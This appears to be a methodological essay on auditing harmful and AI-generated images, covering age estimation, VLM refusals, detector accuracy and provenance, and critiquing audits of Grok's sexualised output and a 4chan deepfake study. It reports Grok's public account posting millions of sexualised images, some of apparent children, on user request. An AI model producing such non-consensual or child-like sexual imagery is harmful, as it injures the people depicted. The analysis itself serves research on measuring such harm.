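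A hash count can fall because more of the illegal images are new, even if their total number stays the same. Suppose a platform has 100 illegal images in each of two years, and a hash list matches 80% of the older images and none of the new ones. In the first year 50 of the images are new, and the software finds 40. In the second year 90 are new, and it finds 8. The company could announce an 80% reduction although the number of illegal images had not changed. Hash matches are good evidence that particular known images are present, and an auditor should report them as such and list hotline confirmations of new images separately.

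Hashing also spares people from viewing the same abuse repeatedly. Exposure harms assessors, so organisations limit it even when this makes their data less complete. IWF, for example, records the severity of a video but not the details of each child, partly to protect its assessors. An auditor of lawful but degrading images faces a milder version of this trade-off. Blurring images or showing them in grey makes the task less distressing but may hide details that the label depends on, so coders should label at least a small sample with and without these changes. Coders should also be free to skip images, and the auditor must then count those images as missing rather than quietly replace them with easier ones.

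### How old somebody looks

Any count of minors relies on coders judging age from appearance, and they can be wrong. AI Forensics wrote of people "suspected of being minors", and the same caution applies to the 101 sexualised images of children that CCDH identified in its sample of Grok's output.

Age-estimation software has the same difficulty. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2024 that the best algorithm's average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. Those photographs are sharp and show real people facing the camera. Make-up, odd angles and image editing probably make the task harder.

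An average error of three years matters little when somebody is 45. Near 18 it ruins a count. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software will place about 30% of 20-year-olds under 18, and about 30% of 16-year-olds at 18 or over. In a collection with 1,000 images of 20-year-olds and 50 of 16-year-olds, it would report 335 minors:

0.30 × 1,000 + 0.70 × 50 = 335

The auditor could count only people whom the software places under 14. That would reduce the number of adults wrongly counted as minors to about 55, but the count would include only 15 of the 50 real minors.

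Human judgments of age are not a dependable reference either. IWF's assessors judge ages every working day and still need a subcategory called "age in question". If an image began as a photograph of an identifiable person, the auditor may be able to find out that person's real age, which is a better reference than any panel's judgment. For a wholly generated person, the auditor can measure how many coders think the person looks under 18. It makes sense to report cases where nearly all coders judged the person to be a child separately from cases where they disagreed. Coders can make these judgments only for images they may lawfully see.

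### Images that a model will not label

A VLM sometimes returns no label, which causes what Luo and colleagues called rejection bias. The model may decline the request, or the provider's filter may block the image before the model processes it. Auditors should not send suspected child abuse material to a model, because uploading an image gives another company a copy. US providers must report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house once they become aware of it.

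Refusals are an especially harmful kind of missing data, because filters react to the same features that the auditor is counting. Refusal rates for climate images or campaign photographs are of little use in predicting refusals in an audit of harmful imagery. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 random images. The model refuses 60 and labels the other 940, marking 100 of those as sexualised. For simplicity, assume that every label is correct.

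| What the auditor does with the 60 refusals | Reported prevalence |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out (100 of 940) | 10.6% |
| Counts them all as not sexualised | 10.0% |
| Counts them all as sexualised | 16.0% |
| Has people label 30 at random, finds 24 sexualised, and doubles that | 14.8% |

The true share in the sample must lie between the limits in the second and third rows. The gap between them equals the refusal rate, here 6 points, and a larger sample would not narrow it. That gap may be tolerable for a common category, but if the model had marked only 5 images, the limits would be 0.5% and 6.5%, and the audit would have established very little.

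The first two rows show the most likely mistakes. Many analysis programs drop missing values by default, which assumes that refused images resemble the others. A script that searches each answer for the word "yes" will silently record a refusal as a "no". An auditor should give refusals a separate code and publish how many there were.

Human labels solve most of the problem if people may view the refused images. Adding only 30 labels moved the estimate in the table from 10.6% to 14.8%. Prediction-powered inference can also handle refusals. The auditor gives every refused image the same provisional label, probably "sexualised", and uses the human labels in a random calibration sample to correct the resulting error. The sample has to include refused images in their natural proportion. If the law bars coders from viewing them, this correction no longer works, and the auditor has only the limits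 and whatever a hotline can confirm.

Refusals can also create a false trend. If 148 of the 1,000 images in the table are sexualised, an auditor who ran the same images in January, when the provider's filter was looser, might have seen the model refuse 10 images, 8 of them sexualised, and mark 140 of the remaining 990 as sexualised, or 14.1%. By June the filter has tightened and the share marked, excluding refusals, is 10.6%, so the apparent prevalence has dropped by a quarter even though the images are identical.

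Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer avoids the commercial provider's filter and unannounced changes, and keeps the images in-house. Prasse and colleagues found that such models are slightly less accurate, but the loss is worth accepting if the commercial model refuses many of the images that matter. Open-weight models can still refuse, because their developers often train them to, so the auditor has to count their refusals too. Possessing an illegal image is still unlawful when the model runs locally.

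## Manipulated images that human coders cannot recognise

A coder who is allowed to look at an image may still be unable to label it correctly. Content analysis assumes that a careful person with clear rules can see the right answer, which is reasonable for clothing or the number of people in a photograph. But "AI-made" and "edited" describe how somebody produced the file, and the picture may contain no visible sign of that.

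### How well people do

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators turned the descriptions into 1,200 synthetic counterparts. In an online test, 136 people without forensic training each judged 10 real and 10 synthetic images. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers marked "unsure". Four VLMs judged all 1,400 images.

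| Images | People who called them synthetic | VLMs that called them synthetic (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

Participants called 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro images synthetic but only 35.8% of the real photographs, so Tan and colleagues are slightly too harsh in describing people's results on the two hardest generators as no better than chance. Still, the 12.7-point gap is Youden's J, and a coder with a J that low is almost useless for estimating prevalence. Participants could not zoom in, so trained coders with better tools might do better.

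The results for faces are more encouraging. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on portraits from five generators. Participants who saw one image at a time were right 75% to 82% of the time when the synthetic faces came from GPT-5's image tool, but only 57% to 58% of the time when they came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. So newer images are not always harder to recognise. Guo and colleagues think the GPT-5 portraits were easier to recognise because they looked polished and idealised.

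A short video and five practice questions about GPT-5's typical flaws also raised accuracy on single images to 94%, and a follow-up across all the generators five months later found no significant decline. But an auditor rarely knows which generator produced an image. General training on all five generators produced no significant gain on GPT-5 faces, and it lowered accuracy on single Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 88% to 81%.

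The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Tan and colleagues had their generators imitate poor lighting and cluttered backgrounds, which hides the polished look, and anyone trying to pass off a fake can do the same. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult Midjourney pictures, and its 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people recognised 58% of AI-made images of everyday scenes but 40% of those showing special scenarios. Error rates measured on one collection of images therefore do not apply to another, whether the coder is a person or a model.

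Discussion among coders still leaves many errors. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where users debate whether pictures and videos are real. Submitters had supplied the answer for 285 posts, and the group's overall leaning was right for 72.3% of them. The group missed 24 of the 119 AI-made posts and suspected 55 of the 166 real ones, so it would have counted 150 posts as AI-made, 26% too many. The odds of mistaking a real post for AI also rose by about 16% a month. If an auditor's coders grow similarly more suspicious, the audit will show AI-made images increasing even if their share is constant.

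### When coders agree and are wrong

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are AI-made and only half of those have visible flaws. Two careful coders both mark only the 100 visibly flawed images as AI-made. Their alpha is 1, but they report a prevalence of 10% instead of 20%.

A VLM that responds to the same flaws as the coders gets a perfect score against these labels. A better detector that finds 180 of the 200 manipulated images, with no false alarms, gets a precision of 56%, because 80 of its correct detections count as false positives. Prediction-powered inference would move its estimate of the share of manipulated images from 18% to 10%, further from the true 20%. No method that treats the coders' labels as the truth can recover the 100 manipulated images they missed.

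Models can also agree on a wrong label. The four VLMs in Tan and colleagues' test recognised 28, 14, 3 and 2 of the 200 images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as fake. Even if no two models recognised the same image, all four agreed that at least 153 of the fakes were real.

Coders' labels can still support a narrower claim about the share of images that trained coders recognise as AI-made. An auditor should test the coders on pictures known to be real before calling that share a minimum, because coders who mistake real pictures for AI-made ones can push it above the true figure, as happened on Reddit.

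### How well detectors do

Dedicated detectors are programs trained to separate real images from generated ones, often by statistical traces that people cannot see. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three detectors with three VLMs on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made. The labels came from Community Notes, X's system for users to add corrections to misleading posts. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) used 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, posted on X in April 2026, and 2,000 Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014.

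| Test | System | AI-made images found | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Gemma 3 (VLM) | 70% | 31% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | GPT-5-mini (VLM) | 55% | 15% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | B-Free (detector) | 53% | 28% |
| Ali | Hive (commercial detector, 400 images) | 84% | 0% |
| Ali | Open-source ensemble | 79% | 5.5% |
| Ali | Community Forensics (open-source detector) | 7.5% | 0.05% |

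The VLMs that never flagged a real photograph in Tan and colleagues' test were different models tested on different pictures. Some of the false alarms on X may also be labelling errors. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned the labels with keyword rules and Gemma 3, and hand checks confirmed 91% of the labels for AI-made images and 92% of those for real, miscaptioned images. Gemma 3 may have scored well partly because it helped make the labels.

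Detection declined as generators improved. Gemma 3 found 82% of the AI-made images from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025, while its false positive rate stayed near 31%. If the true share of AI-made images rose from 20% to 25% over that period, the measured share would fall from 41% to 39%. Newer detectors recover some of the loss. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that older designs averaged 62% to 70% accuracy on recent generators and newer ones 83% to 87%, counting real and AI-made images equally. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

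Hive's result looks good enough for an audit, but even with no errors on 200 real photographs, its false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, about half of Hive's detections would be false if 2% of a collection were AI-made. The Flickr photographs are also at least a decade old, and modern phones process pictures far more heavily. Ali found that Community Forensics separated the two sets fairly well, but at a cut-off far below its default. An auditor could find the right cut-off for such a detector using a few hundred images of known origin.

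### Truth from outside the picture

If neither coders nor software can reliably recognise manipulated images, the reference labels must be based on evidence of where each file came from. Several kinds of evidence exist, but each is available for only some images.

| Source of truth | Images it covers | Effect on a prevalence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known source account | Images that an AI system's own account posts | Complete for that account, no information about others |
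| Embedded provenance data | Files from tools that add the data, if nobody has removed it | Too low, especially for images meant to deceive |
| Watermark | Output of participating generators since they began marking it | Too low, and rises as more companies take part |
| Original photograph | Edits whose source the auditor can find | Too many celebrities and public photographs |
| Fact-checkers' findings | Images that somebody thought worth checking | Too many viral and political images |

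A known account is the most convincing of these. When Grok's public account generates an image in reply to a user, coders know the image is AI-made without having to judge from how it looks.

Embedded data is less dependable. Many AI tools attach a signed record of how a file was made, under a standard called C2PA. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable signals. They posted the files on four platforms, which automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7. When they downloaded the posts, most of the embedded data was gone, though the signals read by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools had survived.

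An auditor who counts platform labels is therefore partly measuring how diligently each platform applies them. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' main collection, 34% of Instagram posts carried an AI label, compared with 5% of X posts. Some of that gap may reflect labelling practice, since X left more of the test uploads unlabelled.

Watermarks sit in the pixels, so they can survive the loss of embedded data. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had adopted Google's watermark, SynthID. Ali checked 200 of the GPT-Image-2 pictures from X and found the watermark in none of the 145 posted from 21 to 24 April, but in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April. It appeared in none of the 200 real photographs. Anyone who had used SynthID to track AI images that week would have reported a sudden surge that came only from OpenAI's change in practice. People who run an open-weight generator on their own computers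 can avoid watermarks.

An auditor can usually prove that a picture was edited by finding the original. But search engines index photographs of celebrities far better than photographs from private accounts. Suppose a forum has 100 edits of celebrities and 100 of private individuals, and an auditor finds the originals for 80 of the celebrity edits and 20 of the others. Celebrities would appear in 80% of the confirmed edits, although they appear in only half of all the edits on the forum.

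Fact-checkers can draw on witnesses, satellite images and earlier publications. But they choose what to check, and they rarely have reason to look at a fake that circulates among a few classmates. Some Community Notes cite answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. Testing VLMs against such notes can be circular, because the reference label may be based on another model's output.

These sources are much better at confirming that an image is AI-made than that it is real, because a file without a watermark or note may still be fake. To measure false positives, an auditor needs photographs of known origin. Photographs taken before image generators existed, such as those Ali used, are a safe choice, but error rates on them may not hold for the photographs people post today.

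### Two recent prevalence figures

Besides testing uploads, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for 15 words linked to social risks, such as "war" and "migrants", and five linked to AI. The search returned 10,722 posts. Three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 500, stratified by platform and keyword type. The pairs of coders who labelled most of the sample reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a post was generated or manipulated, before settling their differences by discussion.

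They identified 177 posts (35%) as at least partly generated or manipulated, or 141 (28%) excluding illustrations and infographics that could have been made with any software. Neither percentage applies to a whole platform, because a fifth of the sample came from searches for AI content. Fakes realistic enough to pass as authentic made up 11% of the posts from the risk-related searches.

Rijsbosch and colleagues used no detector for this count, so the main concern is coder error. They call their figures a likely lower bound because they required clear signs of AI. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the coders had found no such signs in them. Among the posts the coders recognised as AI-made or 3D-rendered, 58% had a label or another visible disclosure. If unrecognised images are labelled about as often, and all five labels were right, the coders missed about nine posts (5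 / 0.58). The true number is probably higher, because people who make convincing fakes have more reason to remove the signals that trigger a label.

The other figure comes from Chrysidis and colleagues, who classified 16.3% of about 66,000 images with Community Notes as AI-generated. They checked 100 images in each category by hand but did not adjust the result for labelling errors. As a rough adjustment, if 9% of the AI-generated labels are wrong, 14.8% of the images are correctly labelled AI-generated. Some of the images wrongly labelled as miscaptioned (8% of that category) or edited (5%) could also be AI-generated. They could add up to 6 points, so the share lies between 14.8% and 20.8% before sampling error. This range applies only to images that drew a note and were still online when the researchers collected them. AI-generated images were also 1.56 times as common among the most popular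 noted posts as among noted posts in general, so a sample of viral posts would give a higher figure.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of text, treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement and estimates the detector's error rates together with prevalence. Its published interval therefore covers both detection and sampling error. An auditor of images could do the same with enough images of known origin.

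### A chain of classifiers on a 4chan board

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They collected 49,874 images and videos over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 as AI-made sexual content. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. Both results depend on several classifiers run in sequence.

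| Stage | Method | Result | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Off-the-shelf filter | Discards other images | Use in earlier studies, no test on this board |
| AI generation | Hive | 13,539 images | An earlier study of artworks |
| Partial edits | Classifier tuned for this study | 2,363 images | F1 of 1.0 on 42 images |
| Videos | All counted as AI-made | 8,203 videos | Hand check of 200, over 98% AI-made |
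| Celebrity or not | Gemini, in two steps | Sorts all 24,105 | 88% accuracy on 100 images |

Later stages cannot recover an image that the first filter wrongly discards. An authentic photograph that Hive wrongly flags goes on to the last stage, which sorts it as a celebrity or non-celebrity fake.

The partial-edit stage exists because Hive tends to miss pictures in which only the clothing has been altered. To build the classifier, Cui and colleagues matched 103 original photographs with their edited versions, then used 164 of the 206 images for training and 42 for validation. If half of the 42 were originals, a perfect score is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 16%. The team also used early stopping, which normally means using the validation results to decide when to end training, so the score probably overstates the classifier's accuracy.

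A more serious problem is that the originals show people dressed and the edits show them undressed, so a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising nudity. But in the chain, the classifier receives only explicit images that Hive has classified as real, and it might mark authentic ones as edits. The validation images can't reveal this error because they also pair dressed originals with undressed edits. A few hundred authentic explicit photographs would have been a better test.

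This stage supplied only a tenth of the items, which limits how much its errors could affect the results. Even if all 2,363 of these items were authentic photographs of non-celebrities, removing them would leave a non-celebrity share of 51%.

The video check is sounder because the 200 videos were a random sample from the board. About 4% of the videos could still be something other than AI video. The checkers had to recognise AI video by eye, but the clip lengths support their judgements. Three-quarters of the videos last 5 to 8 seconds, which is consistent with the default output of popular generators.

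The celebrity classifier matters most for the headline figure. At face value, 88% accuracy means that 12 of every 100 items are in the wrong group. If all 12 are celebrities whom the classifier took for ordinary people, the true non-celebrity share is

55.8 − 12 = 43.8%

and if all 12 are ordinary people whom it took for celebrities, the share is

55.8 + 12 = 67.8%

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. But there is no majority if 9 of the 12 errors are missed celebrities. Because the test used only 100 images, the accuracy could also be as low as 80%, which would widen the range to about 36% to 76%.

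Missed celebrities may be the more common error. Cui and colleagues count influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, and no model is likely to recognise all of them. An early version of the classifier too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities, so the team added a second step to check its first answer. In the prompt for that step, they tell Gemini to be very careful before confirming a celebrity, and describe messy backgrounds and uneven lighting as typical of ordinary people's photographs. The classifier could easily label a famous person in a casual snapshot as ordinary. The people who labelled the 100 test images may have missed minor influencers too, and the accuracy figure would not show those errors.

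Even the lowest estimate is more than seven times as high as 4.7%, so the contrast holds under any of these assumptions. It is weaker evidence of a change over time, which is how Cui and colleagues interpret it. Earlier research centred on places such as MrDeepFakes, a now-closed site that allowed only celebrity targets, so the two figures could differ this much even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

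Other numbers in the study better support the claim that ordinary people are now the main targets. Of 16,876 requests on the board, 74.7% concerned non-celebrities, which would still be a majority if the figure were off by 12 or even 20 points. Counting people instead of items would probably also strengthen the claim. The celebrity items show about 2,700 different people, so non-celebrities outnumber them if each non-celebrity appears in fewer than five items on average. Cui and colleagues say that each appears in only a small number.

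The simplest improvement would be to publish how many of the 12 errors on the test images went in each direction. Researchers could also check edits against the original photographs that many requests on the board include. They could not use these requests to estimate the share of non-celebrities directly, because 72% of the 3,814 requests that software matched to a response concerned non-celebrities, compared with 55.8% of all items.

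## Three counts of Grok's sexualised images

Grok has a public account on X. Users can mention it in a reply and ask for a picture, and it posts the result in the same thread. It could edit photographs there from about April 2025. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users sent the account a very large number of requests to undress women or put them in bikinis. Conger and colleagues report that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

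On 8 January, X limited the account's image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced a block on altering photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

### The audits side by side

AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris, published the first estimate. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the account's images on 2 January for *Grok Unleashed*, and the group released the results three days later. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) both published their estimates on 22 January.

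| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Population | Posts by Grok's account | Posts by Grok's account, 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January | Posts by Grok's account, 4.6 million |
| Sample | 20,000, with no filter for content | 525,000 | 20,000, random |
| Definition | Person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexual image containing a woman | Photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or in underwear or swimwear, or showing sexual fluids |
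| Labeler | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Two AI models | An AI tool |
| Human check | 100 images | A selection of posts | Manual review |
| Result | 53% | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or 3.0 million |

Bouchaud used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, to record whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they were in minimal attire and whether they were a recognisable public figure. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to decide whether an image was sexual. Their article links to Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects matching a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores content against OpenAI's own categories. If those were the two models, the definition of "sexual" came largely from OpenAI rather than a codebook.

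The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, and 101 of those as probably showing children. It scaled these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338. The estimates are not accurate to the last digit, since sampling error alone is about 30,000 either way on the larger one.

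All three auditors counted only what Grok's account had posted, so their counts would miss Grok images that users posted themselves. In late December xAI, the company that makes Grok, added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains that the button took users to Grok's website, from which they could post the result themselves.

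### Why the percentages differ

The three results are closer than they look, because the New York Times counted only women. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so the comparable figure is

0.53 × 0.81 ≈ 43%

which is almost the same as the newspaper's 41%. If women also made up 81% of the images that CCDH counted, its figure for women would be 53%. Borrowing a ratio from another group's sample is risky, but it suggests that about half of the 24-point gap between the newspaper and CCDH comes from whom they counted.

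The difference in dates explains little of the rest of that gap. CCDH's period began two days before the newspaper's, which added about 0.2 million images to the total. Even if all of those were sexualised, CCDH's share for the other nine days would still be about 63%. Conger and colleagues also labelled images from only seven days and applied the result to nine, which matters more. They do not state how they chose the 525,000 images, so it is unclear whether the sample represents even those seven days.

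Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining difference between the counts. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of somebody in swimwear, as well as fully clothed people in sexual positions. A moderation model may well classify an ordinary bikini picture as harmless. Musk's picture of himself, which is clearly consensual, meets the definitions of CCDH and AI Forensics but not the newspaper's.

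Using two models in sequence also tends to lower a count, because an image has to pass both. If each model found 90% of the images it should and their misses were independent, together they would find 81%. With no false positives, they would measure a true share of 50% as about 41%. This supports the newspaper's description of its estimate as conservative.

The 12-point gap between AI Forensics and CCDH is harder to attribute to specific causes. CCDH's definition is broader in most respects, although it leaves out drawings. The collection periods overlap by only four days, and most of CCDH's images probably date from after AI Forensics had stopped collecting. Requests for sexualised pictures may have become more common as the trend spread. If the groups had labelled a few hundred of each other's images, they could have separated the effect of the definitions from that of the dates.

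### What a check of 100 images can confirm

Bouchaud's evidence for the accuracy of Gemini's labels is a footnote, which reports that a manual examination of 100 images "confirmed these fractions". For a share near 53%, the margin of error on 100 images is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percentage points. If exactly 53 of the 100 images showed minimal attire, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The check would have exposed a model that doubled the true share, but probably not one that was eight points out. By comparison, the sampling error on 20,000 randomly chosen images is only 0.7 points, so almost all the uncertainty about the 53% lies in the labels and in how the images were collected.

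The same 100 images could have established more. Suppose the person and Gemini had disagreed on six of them, with three errors in each direction. The difference between the human and the model share would then be zero, with a margin of

1.96 × √6 / 100 ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points. Comparing the labels image by image halves the uncertainty, because both shares come from the same pictures and most of the luck in drawing them cancels out. Bouchaud may have made this comparison, but the report gives only the conclusion. A table with four numbers would have been enough.

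A sample of 100 is too small to check the labels for rare categories. Gemini labelled 2% of the images as showing somebody aged 18 or younger, so the sample would have included about two of them. Bouchaud also doesn't report how many images Gemini refused to label. If it had refused 5%, and all of those showed minimal attire, the share of images showing minimal attire would rise from 53% to about 55%.

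### What an F1 of 95% allows

The only accuracy figure for CCDH's labels comes second-hand. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the AI news site Creati.ai, reports that CCDH's AI-assisted process identified photorealistic sexualised images with an F1 of 95%. The article does not give recall, precision or the size of the test set.

Even without those figures, the F1 limits how wrong the count can be. Since the reported share divided by the true share equals recall divided by precision,

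true share = reported share × precision / recall

The true share is lowest when recall is 1 and highest when precision is 1. If recall is 1, an F1 of 0.95 requires a precision of 0.95 / (2 − 0.95), or 0.905, so the true share is 0.65 × 0.905, or 59%. If precision is 1, recall is 0.905 and the true share is 0.65 / 0.905, or 72%. Between 2.7 and 3.3 million of the 4.6 million images are therefore sexualised.

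That range assumes that the test images resembled the 20,000 in the sample. If CCDH tested its tool mainly on clear cases, the F1 on ordinary Grok output would be lower. At an F1 of 0.85, the same calculation gives a range of 48% to 88%, or 2.2 to 4.1 million images, though the upper end is hard to believe.

It is unclear how much human review narrowed this range. *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (MLex, 2026) describes CCDH's method as AI-assisted classification and manual review. In SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson says the estimate rested on a "manually reviewed, representative sample". If people checked all 20,000 labels, the final count is in effect a human count, and the tool's F1 hardly matters. If they checked only the images that the tool had flagged, they removed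 false positives but did not find the images it had missed, so 65% is more likely to be too low.

### The estimate of 23,338 images of children

Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 231 posted images. The group found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in the sample, a count with a 95% interval of about 82 to 123. Multiplying by 231 gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000 posted images. This range accounts only for sampling error.

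The F1 of 95% provides almost no further assurance, because these 101 images make up less than 1% of those that CCDH classified as sexualised. A tool could have missed all of them and lost less than half a point of overall F1. The accuracy of the count depends mostly on how many images of children were missed among the other 19,899. If one in 200 of those showed children, the true number would be about twice as high. Confirming the 101 by hand would not reveal the missed images, and checking the rest is difficult when the law restricts what people may view.

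Correcting errors in judging age could also lower the estimate. If 20 of the 101 were young-looking adults and the tool had missed no children, the estimate would be about 18,700.

AI Forensics' sample gives a much lower figure. Gemini put the apparent age at 18 or under in 2% of the images, or about 400. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of CCDH's. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 like these, or 5,000 to 10,000 after allowing for sampling error.

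The two groups measured different things. CCDH also counted boys, as well as clothed children in sexual positions, and its images are mostly from later dates. Bouchaud looked only at people whom Gemini had already judged to be 18 or younger, and so would have missed a 16-year-old whom Gemini took for 20. The account probably posted thousands of sexualised images of people who look like children. The figure of about 23,000 is one group's best estimate, and its real uncertainty is larger than its sampling error.

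### The fall to below 10%

AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January and reported that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%.

The fall from 53% to 10% is very probably real. Constant error rates would have made it look smaller than it was. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%, for example, the true shares would be about 56% and 6%. A change in the model could have produced the whole drop only if its sensitivity had fallen by about four-fifths. AI Forensics' brief does not give the size of the second sample or the model version, but a change this large would be obvious in a few hundred images.

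The cause is less certain, because the people using the account had changed. Verified users had generated 22% of the images before X restricted the feature, and they generated virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose 10% of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire, compared with 65% of everyone else's:

0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

Excluding the other users would then have lowered the share to 10% without any new safeguard. Such a sharp contrast between paying and non-paying users is hard to believe. AI Forensics evidently knew which users were verified, and could test for the contrast by comparing verified and unverified users in its first sample.

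A block on particular requests probably caused much of any fall in sexualised images. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on 8 January it had stopped the account from responding to prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people. But users may also have moved to requests just outside the definition. Conger and colleagues found that after X announced its block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A model looking for "underwear, bikinis" may label such pictures either way, so part of any fall could come from a switch to slightly larger garments. An auditor could check this by adding a separate code for leotards and one-piece swimsuits and applying it to both samples.

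The share also doesn't measure the total number of images. The restriction to paying users greatly reduced that total, so the number of minimally dressed people on the account fell by more than the percentages suggest. The number may have risen in private use. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. But nobody knows how typical those conversations were, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for Grok's app and website.

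X told the Privacy Commissioner that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The Commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. X's figure does not contradict the larger fall that AI Forensics reported, because X was counting violations of its own rules, and many pictures of people in bikinis may never have broken them.

### Claims the counts can and cannot support

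For practical purposes, we can rely on the claim that Grok's account posted more than a million sexualised images of women in under two weeks. Even if the newspaper's models missed no such images, more than 44% of the images they flagged would have to be wrong for the true number to be below a million. The newspaper's staff looked at a selection of the flagged posts and are unlikely to have missed so many mistakes. CCDH's figure of three million covers men, women and children, and two-thirds of it would have to be wrong for the true total to be below a million.

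The rates also roughly agree with a separate estimate. The Privacy Commissioner cites news reports of more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, while the New York Times total works out at about 8,300 and CCDH's at about 11,400.

We can also safely conclude that most of the people shown in minimal attire were women, and that the account posted some sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. It is less clear whether most of the account's images were sexualised. AI Forensics' 53% is too close to half for a check of 100 images to confirm a majority, and the newspaper's 41% excludes men. CCDH's figure supports a majority if its reported accuracy is right and its definition is acceptable.

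None of the groups measured how many images were non-consensual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not consider the prompts, so its estimate combines edits of real photographs with pictures of invented people. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mention Grok and found that in 97.5% of replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This is suggestive, but the figure covers all mentions, including ordinary questions, not just the quarter or more that asked for images.

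Bouchaud could have got much closer to an answer by tracing a few hundred of the minimal-attire images to the requests that produced them and reporting how many were edits of a photograph someone else had posted.

Counting victims would take more information. Gemini recognised a public figure in 6% of the images, and Bouchaud infers that the great majority probably show regular users or niche influencers. But some of the rest may not show real people, and a model can recognise only people who are well known. The auditors also didn't know the true ages of the people shown, so their counts don't show how many actual minors Grok depicted or how many of the images were illegal.

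### How the figures changed in retelling

The day after AI Forensics published, The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reported that over half of all AI-generated images on X showed adults and children "with their clothes digitally removed". The data covered only one account. A person shown in a bikini may also have been wearing one in the original photograph, or may not be a real person.

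A later brief by AI Forensics makes the figures in its original report sound stronger. The report describes 50,000 posts that mention Grok, at least a quarter of which request images, but the brief calls them 50,000 tweets "prompting Grok for image generation". The brief also changes the description of the 2% from "18 years old or younger" to "under 18", though it adds that these people were not necessarily in minimal attire. Without that note, readers could easily mistake the 2% for a count of sexualised children.

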